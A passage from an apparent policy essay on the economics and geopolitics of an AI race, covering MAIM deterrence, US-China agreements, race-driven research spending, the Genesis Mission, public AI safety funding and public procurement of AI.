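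MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The Center for AI Safety lists the other two as nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes domestic chip manufacturing and military use of AI. The plan still involves the state heavily, but the state would aim to stay strong rather than win a monopoly on superintelligence.

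The larger the prize, the more reliable rivals' threat to stop a bid for superintelligence must be to deter it. Suppose a bid costs 30 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. Rivals can deter it if they have a better than 70% chance of stopping it. If success would bring permanent dominance, worth 1,000, they need a better than 97% chance. Deterrence is therefore hardest when the argument for racing is strongest, although rivals would also have more reason to carry out their threat.

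Critics doubt that a country could detect a bid in time. Stokes notes that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than nuclear programmes, because chips, data centres, power supplies and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so their presence doesn't prove that a secret programme exists. Supporters can reply that the largest AI projects need enormous buildings and many staff, which gives spies plenty of opportunities. Spies would probably discover that such a project existed, but they might not learn that researchers in an existing data centre had just found a much better training method.

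It is also unclear what a country should treat as a bid for dominance. China might see Anthropic's use of Claude in AI research as the start of one, while Anthropic's customers would see it as ordinary product development. Supporters can answer that vague threats may still deter, since a government that doesn't know what would trigger an attack has reason to avoid anything that might. But a company that doesn't think it is making a bid won't hold back, and an attack could surprise its government.

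The greatest fear is escalation. In Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Stokes says a cyberattack on an AGI project might not bring major retaliation, because states already half accept such attacks as normal. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him calling the last option, bombing the data centres, "the most dangerous". He wants American agencies to work out in advance what intelligence would justify each step. According to Dir.bg, his report doesn't consider how China would respond to the bombing.

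Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. The safer forms of sabotage may therefore be too weak, and threats to use stronger ones may be hard to believe. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take that risk again if it saw clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

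Defenders can say that the threat of sabotage is most useful if nobody ever has to carry it out, and that an unopposed bid for dominance would be even riskier. That defence works only if holding back protects a country from sabotage. If rivals gain from sabotage anyway, as in the simplest of Root's games, the threat gives a country no reason to hold back.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive attack with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also focus on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want to make AI systems and their infrastructure harder to disrupt and so less tempting to attack. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each country's AI projects remain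 vulnerable. A government that hardens its data centres against criminals and foreign spies may appear to be preparing to escape deterrence.

Resilience could also be a way to compete. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should count their gains from AI minus their losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents does worse than one that gains 80 and loses 10. This is a good reason to invest in hospitals and power grids that can cope with AI failures, unless a rival's lead proves decisive before the avoided losses add up.

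### Keeping several strategies possible

Matt Chessen's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (RAND, September 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can yet say which of these strategies is best. Chessen argues that each relies on unresolved assumptions, and that a government can lose options by committing too early or too late. He wants the United States to build the ability to change course.

In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises the seven strategies the paper compares. The United States could dominate AI and suppress other countries' programmes, develop superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare for advanced AI through informal coordination. It could seek a verified worldwide halt, or stop its own most advanced work and prevent others from continuing theirs, by force if necessary. Acceleration would leave safety to markets and rapid trial and error. The last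 resort would be to build self-sufficient settlements where some people could survive.

The choice depends on five uncertainties:

| What might turn out to be true | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| AI will soon be too dangerous to be worth its benefits | Buying time, building defences and resilience |
| Humans and advanced AI can live together stably | Building and using advanced AI |
| Countries can cooperate to hold back | Cooperative limits |
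| One country can gain a decisive advantage, and the United States can keep it | Possibly acting alone |
| Governments can suppress a rival's programme | Deterrence |

The security argument for racing holds only if the fourth is true, and is much weaker if the third is also true. A government doesn't have to guess today which are true. The paper's recommendations include investing in AI safety, tracking the most advanced systems and the compute behind them, developing ways to verify agreements, and writing emergency plans. Most of these would be useful under several of the strategies.

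Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seat belts or brakes. He has a stake in how Washington treats AI companies, but he is right that options cost money. Some options also rule out others. If the United States keeps the option of dominating AI by building ever larger projects, China may stop believing that the United States would accept a joint limit. To stay flexible, the government therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence would make it commit to one option. Otherwise, each administration can put off the choice until only one option is left.

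### What an agreement with China would need

The two governments had one modest success before the current talks. In November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to reveal anything about its models, and both had their own reasons to want human control.

In September 2026, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names suggest that the governments haven't settled whether they are discussing today's AI or something far more powerful, though they can still work together.

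A channel for governments to discuss AI incidents needs little verification. If an AI agent attacks a Chinese power station from American servers, officials in Washington can explain that they didn't order it, and officials in Beijing can check this against other intelligence. A limit on how fast either country develops AI would be much harder to enforce, because each would have to know that the other wasn't secretly training a forbidden model.

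RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models such an agreement in two stages. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, until AGI arrives, each repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat. The main finding is that a state can't prove it is keeping an agreement if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. The paper therefore recommends compute registers, licences, data centre inspections and incident reports as security measures.

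Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating in the model, but a state that mainly wants to come first holds back only if it expects to be caught and punished. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. Suppose secret racing is worth 10 to a country, but its rival finds out after a year and the country then loses 3 in trade for each year left before AGI. If AGI is ten years away, the country would lose 27 and be better off complying, but if AGI is three years away, it would lose only 6 and be better off cheating.

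The researchers suggest that what a country receives after AGI should depend on how it behaved beforehand. A treaty might promise a share of the benefits to countries that comply, but a country that cheated and gained a decisive advantage could ignore the treaty. They recommend developing such arrangements early, while the threat of punishment can still help enforce them.

Inspections could also expose military or commercial secrets, so the researchers want investment in hardware that could confirm compliance without revealing sensitive information. How feasible an agreement is depends on the rival with more to lose from openness. The United States might therefore gain more by helping China build its own system of oversight, or by sharing monitoring tools, than by perfecting a system that covers only American labs.

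## How a race changes the case for public research funding

The usual argument for public research funding is that companies do too little research because they can't charge everyone who benefits from it. In a race to build AGI, companies may instead do too much of the research that could help them win. The case for public funding therefore depends heavily on which research it would support.

### How companies can do too little research or too much

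Suppose a lab finds a way to train its models with half the electricity. Its engineers talk and some change jobs, and within a year its rivals are saving electricity too. Economists call the rivals' savings spillovers, and the lab had no reason to count them when it set its research budget. Gilbert, in a review of work on competition and innovation, cites studies in which research returns more to society than to the companies that pay for it. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, describe a market that does too little research no matter how many firms compete.

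A race can instead lead firms to spend too much on research. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay for a research project. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize, and luck partly decides when each project finishes. A firm that spends more improves its own chance of winning, partly by reducing its rivals' chances. Because it has no reason to care about their loss, each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group. Too many firms also enter, because new ones keep joining as long as they can expect a profit.

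For example, suppose an invention is worth 100 to whoever makes it first. A project costs 20 and would take five years on average, and each year of waiting makes the prize worth about 5% less. Loury's formula then gives these results:

| Labs | Average wait | Expected profit of each lab | Expected profit of all labs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 24 | 49 |
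| 3 | 20 months | 11 | 32 |
| 4 | 15 months | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 months | −1 | −5 |

Four labs enter because the fourth still expects a small profit, but a fifth would expect a loss. They produce the invention almost four years sooner than one lab would, but together they spend 80 instead of 20.

These figures cover only the labs. If the invention is worth 2,000 to society as a whole, the best number of labs is five, one more than the market supplies. But spillovers have to be very large for the market to supply too few labs. In the example, a fifth lab benefits society only if the invention is worth at least 18 times as much to society as the winner earns. Someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases might accept a ratio that high, while someone who expects it to cause a catastrophe might want no labs at all.

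Some duplication is also worth paying for. Nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, so society usually gains from having several under way, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out. But several projects protect better against failure if they differ. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that competing firms may duplicate each other's work too much, even allowing for this uncertainty. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) adds that competition can make research both too fast and too cautious. AI may be an example, since the leading labs all train large language models and may all fail together if that approach can't reach AGI. A government that wanted AGI would probably add more by funding an unpopular approach than by funding another lab like the existing ones.

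### When one country's gain is another's loss

An advocate of racing can reply that a government doesn't represent all the competitors. Loury counts it as waste when one firm spends money to take the prize from another, but an American official may see taking the prize from a Chinese firm as the purpose of the spending.

Suppose the invention in the example is worth 200 to whichever country gets it, and the United States and China each start with one lab. Each country can expect a net gain of 69. If the United States pays for a second lab, its expected gain rises to 83 and China's falls to 42. This is the best economic argument for subsidising frontier research in a race, and it holds even without spillovers.

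The same argument applies to China, which weakens the case for the subsidy. If China pays for a second lab of its own, its expected gain rises from 42 to 54 and the American gain falls to 54. Both countries then have twice as many labs as they started with, but each expects less than its original 69. The subsidy makes sense for the United States only if China can't or won't match it, or if China would have paid for a second lab anyway.

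### The research that companies leave undone

This problem is much smaller for research that a lab can't use to beat its rivals. Each lab has commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but would rather leave published research on controlling much more capable AI to others, because that research is a public good.

Security has a similar gap. A lab will pay to keep competitors from stealing its trade secrets, but if a foreign army steals a model, most of the harm falls on people other than the lab's shareholders. As for measurement, a developer that pays for its own safety tests has a reason to prefer easy ones. Basic science may take decades to produce anything a company can sell, and by then the useful idea may be in the public domain.

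Even so, public money for safety can indirectly fund faster AI development. If a lab plans to spend $100 million on safety and the government gives it $60 million for the same work, the lab can move $60 million of its own money to building more powerful models. Labs can't as easily offset grants to outside researchers or grants for work that no lab had planned. A government therefore has to look at individual projects, because it can't tell from a budget heading marked "safety" what labs will do with the money they save.

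### What fear of Japan bought in the 1980s

Governments have raced over AI research before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They also planned new machines that would run many processors at once.

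The following year Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take over the computer industry. Japanese companies were already beating American ones in memory chips, so the warning was easy to believe. Several governments paid for programmes of their own, though they had other motives too:

| Programme | Started | Approximate cost |
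|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | $400 million over ten years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units in its first phase, half of it public |

The Japanese researchers built working parallel computers, but few people outside the project used them. Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that specialised machines soon lost their advantage. By 1992 the project was giving its software away.

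DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the American programme and promised a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The vehicle could follow a road slowly but had trouble with shadows. DARPA cut back the AI work late in the decade. The programme advanced parallel computing and speech recognition more than it advanced machines that could think.

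Alvey got British companies and universities to work together but failed to make the country's computer industry competitive. Japan's industry outcompeted Britain's without building a thinking machine, and in 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies in the Fifth Generation project, bought most of ICL, Britain's leading computer maker.

Fear of losing therefore led governments to fund a lot of research quickly, and some of it was good. It also led them to accept their rival's idea of where the technology was going. The programmes put much of their AI effort into systems of hand-written knowledge, and their original plans gave only a small place to neural networks, on which today's AI depends. An official in 1983 could fairly say that $1 billion was cheap insurance in case the Japanese were right. But the money would have prepared governments for more possibilities if less of it had gone to the approach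 that everyone feared Japan would master.

### What research for war does to private research

Economists have studied larger efforts that governments undertook out of fear of a rival, but it is hard to tell what the public money caused. If a government gives research money to industries that are already growing, their later success proves little. If it gives the money to failing industries, the research can look useless even when it helped.

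*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) deals with this by using changes in defence research budgets. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government may spend more on defence research, and aerospace companies will get much more of the money than textile companies. The attack has nothing to do with either industry's commercial prospects, so a later difference in their private research is more likely to be an effect of the public money. The data cover 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009, and French firms from 1980 to 2015.

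One study found that a 10% increase in public research funding led companies to spend 5 to 6% more of their own money on research. In the American aerospace industry in 2002, about $3 billion of defence research brought an estimated $1.9 billion of extra private research. The effect on productivity was small. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which added an estimated 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The study didn't compare defence research with other public research, so it doesn't show that defence research is the best way to encourage innovation.

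If the same happened in AI, a grant for capability research would draw still more private money into the race. Whether that is desirable depends on whether companies already do too much capability research. A grant for safety research could likewise draw private money into safety work, where it would be more welcome.

The effect may be smaller at the frontier of AI. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money helps when companies can't borrow enough, or when it pays for a laboratory or training they can reuse. The largest AI companies have had much less trouble raising money than universities or small start-ups. The supply of experienced AI researchers is also limited in the short run. If a government funds more research than the available people can do, the money may mainly raise their salaries or draw them away from other projects.

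Moretti and colleagues also found that public research in one country leads companies in the same industry abroad to do more research. American public funding for chemical research, for instance, raises private research by German chemical companies. They mention that this could happen because knowledge crosses borders or because foreign companies try to keep up. A government that wants to stay ahead would dislike the effect in either case. It could keep its results secret, but then its own companies would learn less from them too. Safety research doesn't create this conflict, at least when it doesn't help anyone build a more capable system, because the United States also benefits if Chinese labs have fewer accidents.

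### Why the Second World War and the space race had different effects

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicine and other urgent problems. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions the office funded and found that the money helped create clusters of technology companies across the country, with more new high-tech firms and more jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because inventive places attract more inventors and companies.

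The space race looks less impressive as economic policy. NASA's annual budget, in 2021 dollars, grew from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of federal spending. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) examines how this spending affected manufacturing, which required separating the effect of the money from NASA's tendency to hire companies that were already good at the work.

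Kantor and Whalley began with declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, which showed what kinds of technology a country needed to reach space. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, to find the industries in each county that were already suited to the work. Because the list was based on Soviet technology, NASA's own choices of contractor couldn't bias it. They then compared how these industries and others grew between 1947 and 1992. A draft of the paper (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) describes the method in detail and includes the budget figures.

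Companies that received the money grew by 35 to 50% compared with others, but the growth didn't spread to other industries nearby. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), the two economists said that each dollar of spending raised output by only about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives 60 to 80 cents as the usual figure for government spending. The companies hired more people and produced more, but they didn't become much more productive, even decades later. The study leaves out discoveries at universities and NASA's own centres, as well as benefits outside manufacturing.

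Kantor's explanation is that the Moon programme combined existing ideas instead of producing new basic knowledge. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the difference from the war, because the wartime office also funded mostly applied research. Radar and similar inventions may have had more civilian uses, or later defence contracts may have kept the wartime clusters growing. The two studies also measure different outcomes, and a region can have many new technology companies and jobs without a large rise in productivity.

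Whalley draws the more useful lesson for an AGI race, which is to judge a mission mainly by the value of completing it. The United States wanted to put people on the Moon and bring them back, and it did. A government that funds a race to AGI can't assume that by-products would justify the cost of a failed or unnecessary project. It would have to show that reaching AGI sooner was worth the money and the extra danger.

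### The Genesis Mission

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It mainly aims to use AI in science, though people have often compared it with the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy leads it and hopes to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Researchers in universities, companies and national laboratories get data, computing power and AI tools through a shared platform.

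The projects differ greatly. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes one that will train AI on veterans' health records and genetic data to find signs of disease earlier. Another will use AI to speed up the design and testing of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The mission's director, Darío Gil, presents all this as a contest. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports that Gil warned at an event in April 2026 that the United States must not fall behind China in AI-enabled science.

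About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and companies another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies' share includes computing time and access to their models. The agencies' share includes datasets and research facilities as well as grants, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), so it isn't equivalent to $5 billion of new money from Congress.

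The Energy Department's own funding rounds have been smaller. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for projects that included a science cloud and a group developing AI models. In March 2026 it offered $293 million to research teams. By October it had chosen 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If the $293 million covered all of them, the average award would be about $1 million. The department now says the awards advance "Super Intelligence", but after Trump's renaming order the term may mean only that the projects use AI.

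The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for the department's new AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress hadn't passed a final budget by late November, and the department was funded at 2026 levels until 11 December.

It is too early to judge the scientific results. After one year the mission has a platform, funded teams, a consortium of about 70 organisations and hundreds of datasets that AI can now use more easily. FedScoop quotes Gil as saying that a huge amount of work on data remains. Cleaning data is a good use of public money because other researchers can use the cleaned data, and a company in a hurry may skip such dull work. But this progress gives little evidence about whether scientific productivity will double, and officials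 will need to settle how to measure productivity before anyone can say the mission has succeeded.

### Whether Genesis adds research or replaces it

The larger worry is the rest of the science budget. The request that included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers would have cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. It would also have cut the National Science Foundation, a main public funder of basic research, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. The two cuts total almost $6 billion, about five times the supercomputer funding.

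Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, told Liu that Genesis was worth funding but couldn't replace the foundation, which had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. He expects future advances to come partly from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis.

Congress may not adopt the budget request, and an administration might want to cut basic science for reasons unrelated to China. Still, the request shows how a race can distort public research even when it brings in new money. An official can show Congress a supercomputer next year, whereas a grant to a mathematician may lead to nothing, or to a new kind of AI in 2050, and neither result helps anyone claim to be ahead of China now. If fear of losing the race shifts money from such grants to supercomputers, the government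 will fund more of the work that companies already do and less of the work that only government is likely to fund.

### How much governments spend on AI safety research

Public budgets for AI safety are much smaller than those for AI in science. Britain has been one of the more generous funders. In 2023 it gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their dangers. In July 2025 the institute started the Alignment Project, with £15 million from governments, companies and charities for research on keeping AI under human control. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, has set aside £59 million for a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

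Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own safety institute in 2024. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million that year for a similar body, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, partly with charitable money. These sums cover different periods and activities, so they can't simply be added up, but none is large by the industry's standards. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spend more than £100 million on capital investment every hour and a half.

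The comparison understates what public money can do, because most of the companies' spending goes on chips and buildings, while safety research mainly needs people. Employing a thousand safety researchers at $500,000 each, including some computing time, would cost $500 million a year. The four companies invest that much in just over five hours, and it is only slightly more than the Senate committee's ceiling for Genesis.

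Finding a thousand such researchers would be harder than finding the money. If most of them came from the labs' own safety teams, the government would spend a great deal on moving existing researchers and add few new ones. They might publish more in their new jobs, but they would lose access to the most advanced models. Public funding can do more by training new researchers through doctoral grants and university posts, though this takes years.

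Public funding for safety research would also achieve more if the labs had to let outsiders examine unreleased models. A well-funded university team that can use only public products may spend a year studying a danger that has already changed in the labs' unreleased models. A government has data that the labs lack, such as classified information about weapons, so its experts can test whether a model reveals something truly dangerous. These tests are among the clearest cases for public funding, because a private lab couldn't safely publish or sell the results.

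In Gan's model, a slowdown helps only if safety research advances in the meantime. A government that hopes for a slowdown, or thinks an accident might force one, therefore has reason to train and fund safety researchers beforehand. If it waits until the labs have agreed to a twelve-month pause, it could spend most of that year recruiting and reviewing grant applications.

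## Public procurement as a source of demand for new AI

A government can give grants to people trying to invent something, but it can also promise to buy the invention if it works, which may be worth far more to a company. Public authorities in the European Union spend more than €2 trillion a year on goods and services, according to *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2021). Even a small part of that could pay for AI tools that companies wouldn't otherwise develop. It is much less clear that public orders can affect the race to AGI itself.

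### How an order can lead to an invention

Suppose a company is deciding whether to develop a tool that detects whether someone has tampered with an AI model. The research would cost $20 million and has a one in four chance of succeeding. At those odds, the company needs to expect at least $80 million from a working tool to break even. If private customers would bring in only $30 million, it won't start. A government commitment to buy another $50 million worth if the tool works would make the project just worth trying, and the government would pay nothing if the research failed.

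The terms of an order also affect what companies try to improve. Naudé and Dimitri cite research on artificial limbs during the American Civil War and the First World War, which found that how the government bought the limbs influenced whether inventors worked on cost or quality. Early use teaches developers things they couldn't learn in a laboratory. A hospital that tries a new diagnostic system will find faults that its developer missed, and it may have data that no company could collect.

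Ordinary purchases don't seem to have the same effect. German law has explicitly allowed public buyers to ask for innovation since 2009. Naudé and Dimitri describe a study of 3,410 cases, which found that tenders asking for innovation raised German companies' sales of new products and services by €13 billion in 2012, or 0.37% of GDP. Standard tenders had no detectable effect. A ministry that buys a thousand subscriptions to an existing chatbot may get good value, but the purchase probably won't lead to much invention.

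### Four ways to buy something that doesn't exist

The European Commission introduced pre-commercial procurement in 2007. It covers only research and development. The public authority begins by describing its problem to interested companies and openly inviting them to take part. The Commission then suggests three phases:

1. The authority asks a group of companies for initial designs.
2. It chooses some of them to build prototypes.
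3. It asks at least two of the remaining companies to produce a few units, which it tests.

If the authority likes the result, it holds a new competition for the order. Any eligible company can enter, including one that developed a rival product with its own money. A company can therefore complete all three phases and still lose the sale. In return, it normally keeps the intellectual property and can sell the product elsewhere.

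Five European hospitals used this method in 2015 and 2016 to develop an AI system for monitoring intensive care patients remotely. NewCompliance, the Dutch company that came out of the project, later raised venture capital and sold to hospitals in Europe and the United States. The Danish Market Development Fund sponsored a similar project, in which a group of hospitals sought robots that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light. The project finished in 2017, three years before the pandemic made such robots very useful. Naudé and Dimitri chose these cases as successes, so we can't infer from them how often the method fails.

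The innovation partnership, which European law has allowed since 2014, covers both the research and the purchase of the resulting product. The authority can pay in stages and stop after any of them. If the product meets the agreed targets, the authority can buy it from its partner without a new competition. This protects the company from losing the sale to a rival, but it may tie the authority to its partner when another company has a better product.

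In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a certain amount at a set price from companies whose products meet its specification. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation used one to promise $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The promise has to be binding because, once a company has paid for its research, the government could save money by offering a lower price, and a company that expects this won't start. The specification matters just as much, since a bad one could oblige the government to buy a product that passes every test but is of little use.

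Prize competitions pay only for the best entry, so the other entrants bear their own costs, as in the all-pay contests described earlier. Maier (2021), in *Advancing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the U.S. Government*, counted 878 competitions on the U.S. government's Challenge.gov site since 2010. They offered more than $204 million in prizes, an average of about $230,000 per competition. More than 25 of the competitions since 2018 involved building AI models.

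The government often made little use of the contests' results. Maier, of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, gives several reasons. To protect privacy, organisers often replaced real medical records with artificial ones, so the winning models could be less useful in hospitals. They also advertised to small groups of specialists, and put most of their effort into the contest and too little into testing and using the winning models. Maier suggests letting entrants send their models to a secure computer that holds the real data, and offering winners a pilot project or a contract. Jobs may attract more entrants than money. On Kaggle, a website that hosts similar contests, the median contest offering a job drew 80% more teams than the median contest offering money, though only about 14 of 432 contests offered jobs.

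The four methods divide the risk differently:

| Method | What the government pays for | Who loses money if the research fails | Who bears the risk of weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commercial procurement | Research and a few test units | Government and companies | Companies |
| Innovation partnership | Research, then the product | Government and its partners | Government, once it agrees to buy |
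| Advance market commitment | Finished products that meet the specification | Companies | Government, up to the promised amount |
| Prize competition | The best entries | Entrants | The winner |

A government may like advance commitments and prizes because it pays only for success. But a university group or a small company can't easily spend $20 million on a one-in-four chance of success, however large the reward. If such groups are the most likely inventors, the government will have to pay for some failed attempts too.

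### Paying companies to make AI more ethical

In their 2020 contest model, Naudé and Dimitri treated procurement as a second prize in the race to AGI. Their 2021 paper covers narrower AI, such as systems for diagnosing patients or managing traffic. It starts with the complaint that companies and governments have published many principles for ethical AI but given developers little reason to follow them. Pre-commercial procurement could give them one, because a public authority can refuse to fund a company that ignores the principles.

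In their model, the authority pays a company p if its project succeeds and a smaller amount, q, if it fails. The company also earns R from its other customers if the project succeeds. The company's total investment is then:

ln(a × b × (R + p − q)) / b

Here a is the highest chance of success, and b is how quickly spending raises the chance towards that limit. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.1 for each million dollars, and R is $15 million. Without the authority, the first dollar of research would bring in only 75 cents on average, so the company invests nothing. If the authority pays a further $25 million for success and nothing for failure, the first dollar brings in $2 on average. The company keeps investing until another dollar would bring in only $1. By then it has spent $6.9 million and has a 25% chance of success.

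Only the difference between p and q affects how much the company invests. If the authority paid $27 million for success and $2 million for failure, the company would still invest $6.9 million. The company would bear less of the risk, and the authority would spend $2 million more whether the project succeeded or failed.

The authority is more likely to choose a company whose product is more ethical, so the company has a reason to spend money on ethics. In the model, a dollar spent on ethics raises the chance that the product works by as much as a dollar spent on any other research, and it also improves the company's chance of being chosen, so the company would do best to spend its whole budget on ethics. Real developers face a harder choice than the model assumes, because time spent looking for bias in a medical system often leaves less time to make its diagnoses more accurate.

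Naudé and Dimitri's practical advice is more useful than their model. They want authorities to require ethical design from the start, open the product to outside scrutiny, give companies good data and keep records that auditors can check later. Before accepting a prototype, the authority should have it audited independently and attacked by a "red team", which looks for flaws as an opponent would. It should also monitor the system afterwards, because a model that learns from new data may stop behaving as it did in the tests. This requires public bodies to have their own AI experts.

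They also want the companies to cooperate, which is awkward in a procedure that eliminates some of them at each phase. They admit this and suggest using an innovation partnership instead if competition hinders cooperation.

In pre-commercial procurement, public authorities define the need in keeping with the mission of the state, so whether it avoids harmful AI depends on the state. A government that wants to watch its citizens can use the procedure to get better surveillance. I therefore find the expectation that it will avoid harmful AI too generous to the buyer.

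### Government data as part of the payment

China's police have bought a lot of facial recognition software, and the companies that supply it often gain access to government video. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether this access also helped the companies make products for shops and other private customers. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces, far more than most companies could collect themselves.

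The study identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, of which 1,095 had at least one government contract. Beraja and colleagues compared companies whose first police contracts came from areas with many surveillance cameras per person with those whose first contracts came from areas with few. The first group probably received more data, but both groups had won the approval of the police. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because the police may choose better companies.

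Over the next three years, the companies with more data released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20% over their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 52%. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for the companies' age, funding and earlier output.

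The researchers couldn't see how much data each company received, so they inferred it from the cameras. They also counted products, which is a poor measure of their quality, and sorted them by customer using a machine-learning program with a median accuracy of 72%. Still, the result held when they counted only major releases or set a stricter standard for calling a product commercial.

This is good evidence that a public contract can lead to private innovation, at least where government has data that nobody else has. Health, education and basic science may offer similar opportunities. But in this case the police gave companies both money and pictures of people who hadn't agreed to have them shared. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI may increase growth while distorting innovation and infringing on civil liberties.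 They thought governments might be justified in providing data when it has many uses and citizens have few privacy concerns.

### How much the buyer should specify

The US Air Force has tested whether it does better to tell small companies what it wants or to let them propose ideas. Its conventional research competitions asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

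*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares applicants that narrowly won Air Force awards with applicants that narrowly lost. The Air Force ranked applicants by the sum of several evaluators' scores and made awards until it ran out of money, so companies just above and just below the line should have been very similar. The main comparison covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before.

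Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 17%. It raised the chance of getting venture capital by 12 points, compared with an average of about 7%, and the chance of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these, although they were worth about $150,000 and the open ones only $50,000. They did increase a company's chance of winning more awards from the same programme.

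Open competitions attracted younger companies, including the weapons maker Anduril, whose first federal contract was an open award in 2019. That isn't the whole explanation, because openness also helped companies that had applied to conventional competitions before. Howell and colleagues think open awards let companies show the military useful technology that it didn't know about. (Rathje worked for the Air Force, but the comparison relies on its scores and on later contracts, investments and patents, which would be hard to bend in its favour.)

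A government may still be able to steer AI by specifying what it wants, although these results seem to contradict that idea. The open awards worked partly because companies could adapt products they were already developing for private customers. A company won't have a half-finished tool for detecting deception in a superhuman AI if nobody has asked for one. An open competition might also bring a safety agency hundreds of proposals for ordinary security products relabeled as AI safety.

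A government could avoid both problems by specifying a test but not a design. For instance, it could ask for any method that finds deliberately hidden behaviour in a model and let companies choose the approach. The Air Force results offer some support for this, since conventional awards did lead to more patented innovation when their topics were less specific.

### Whether research should lead to an order

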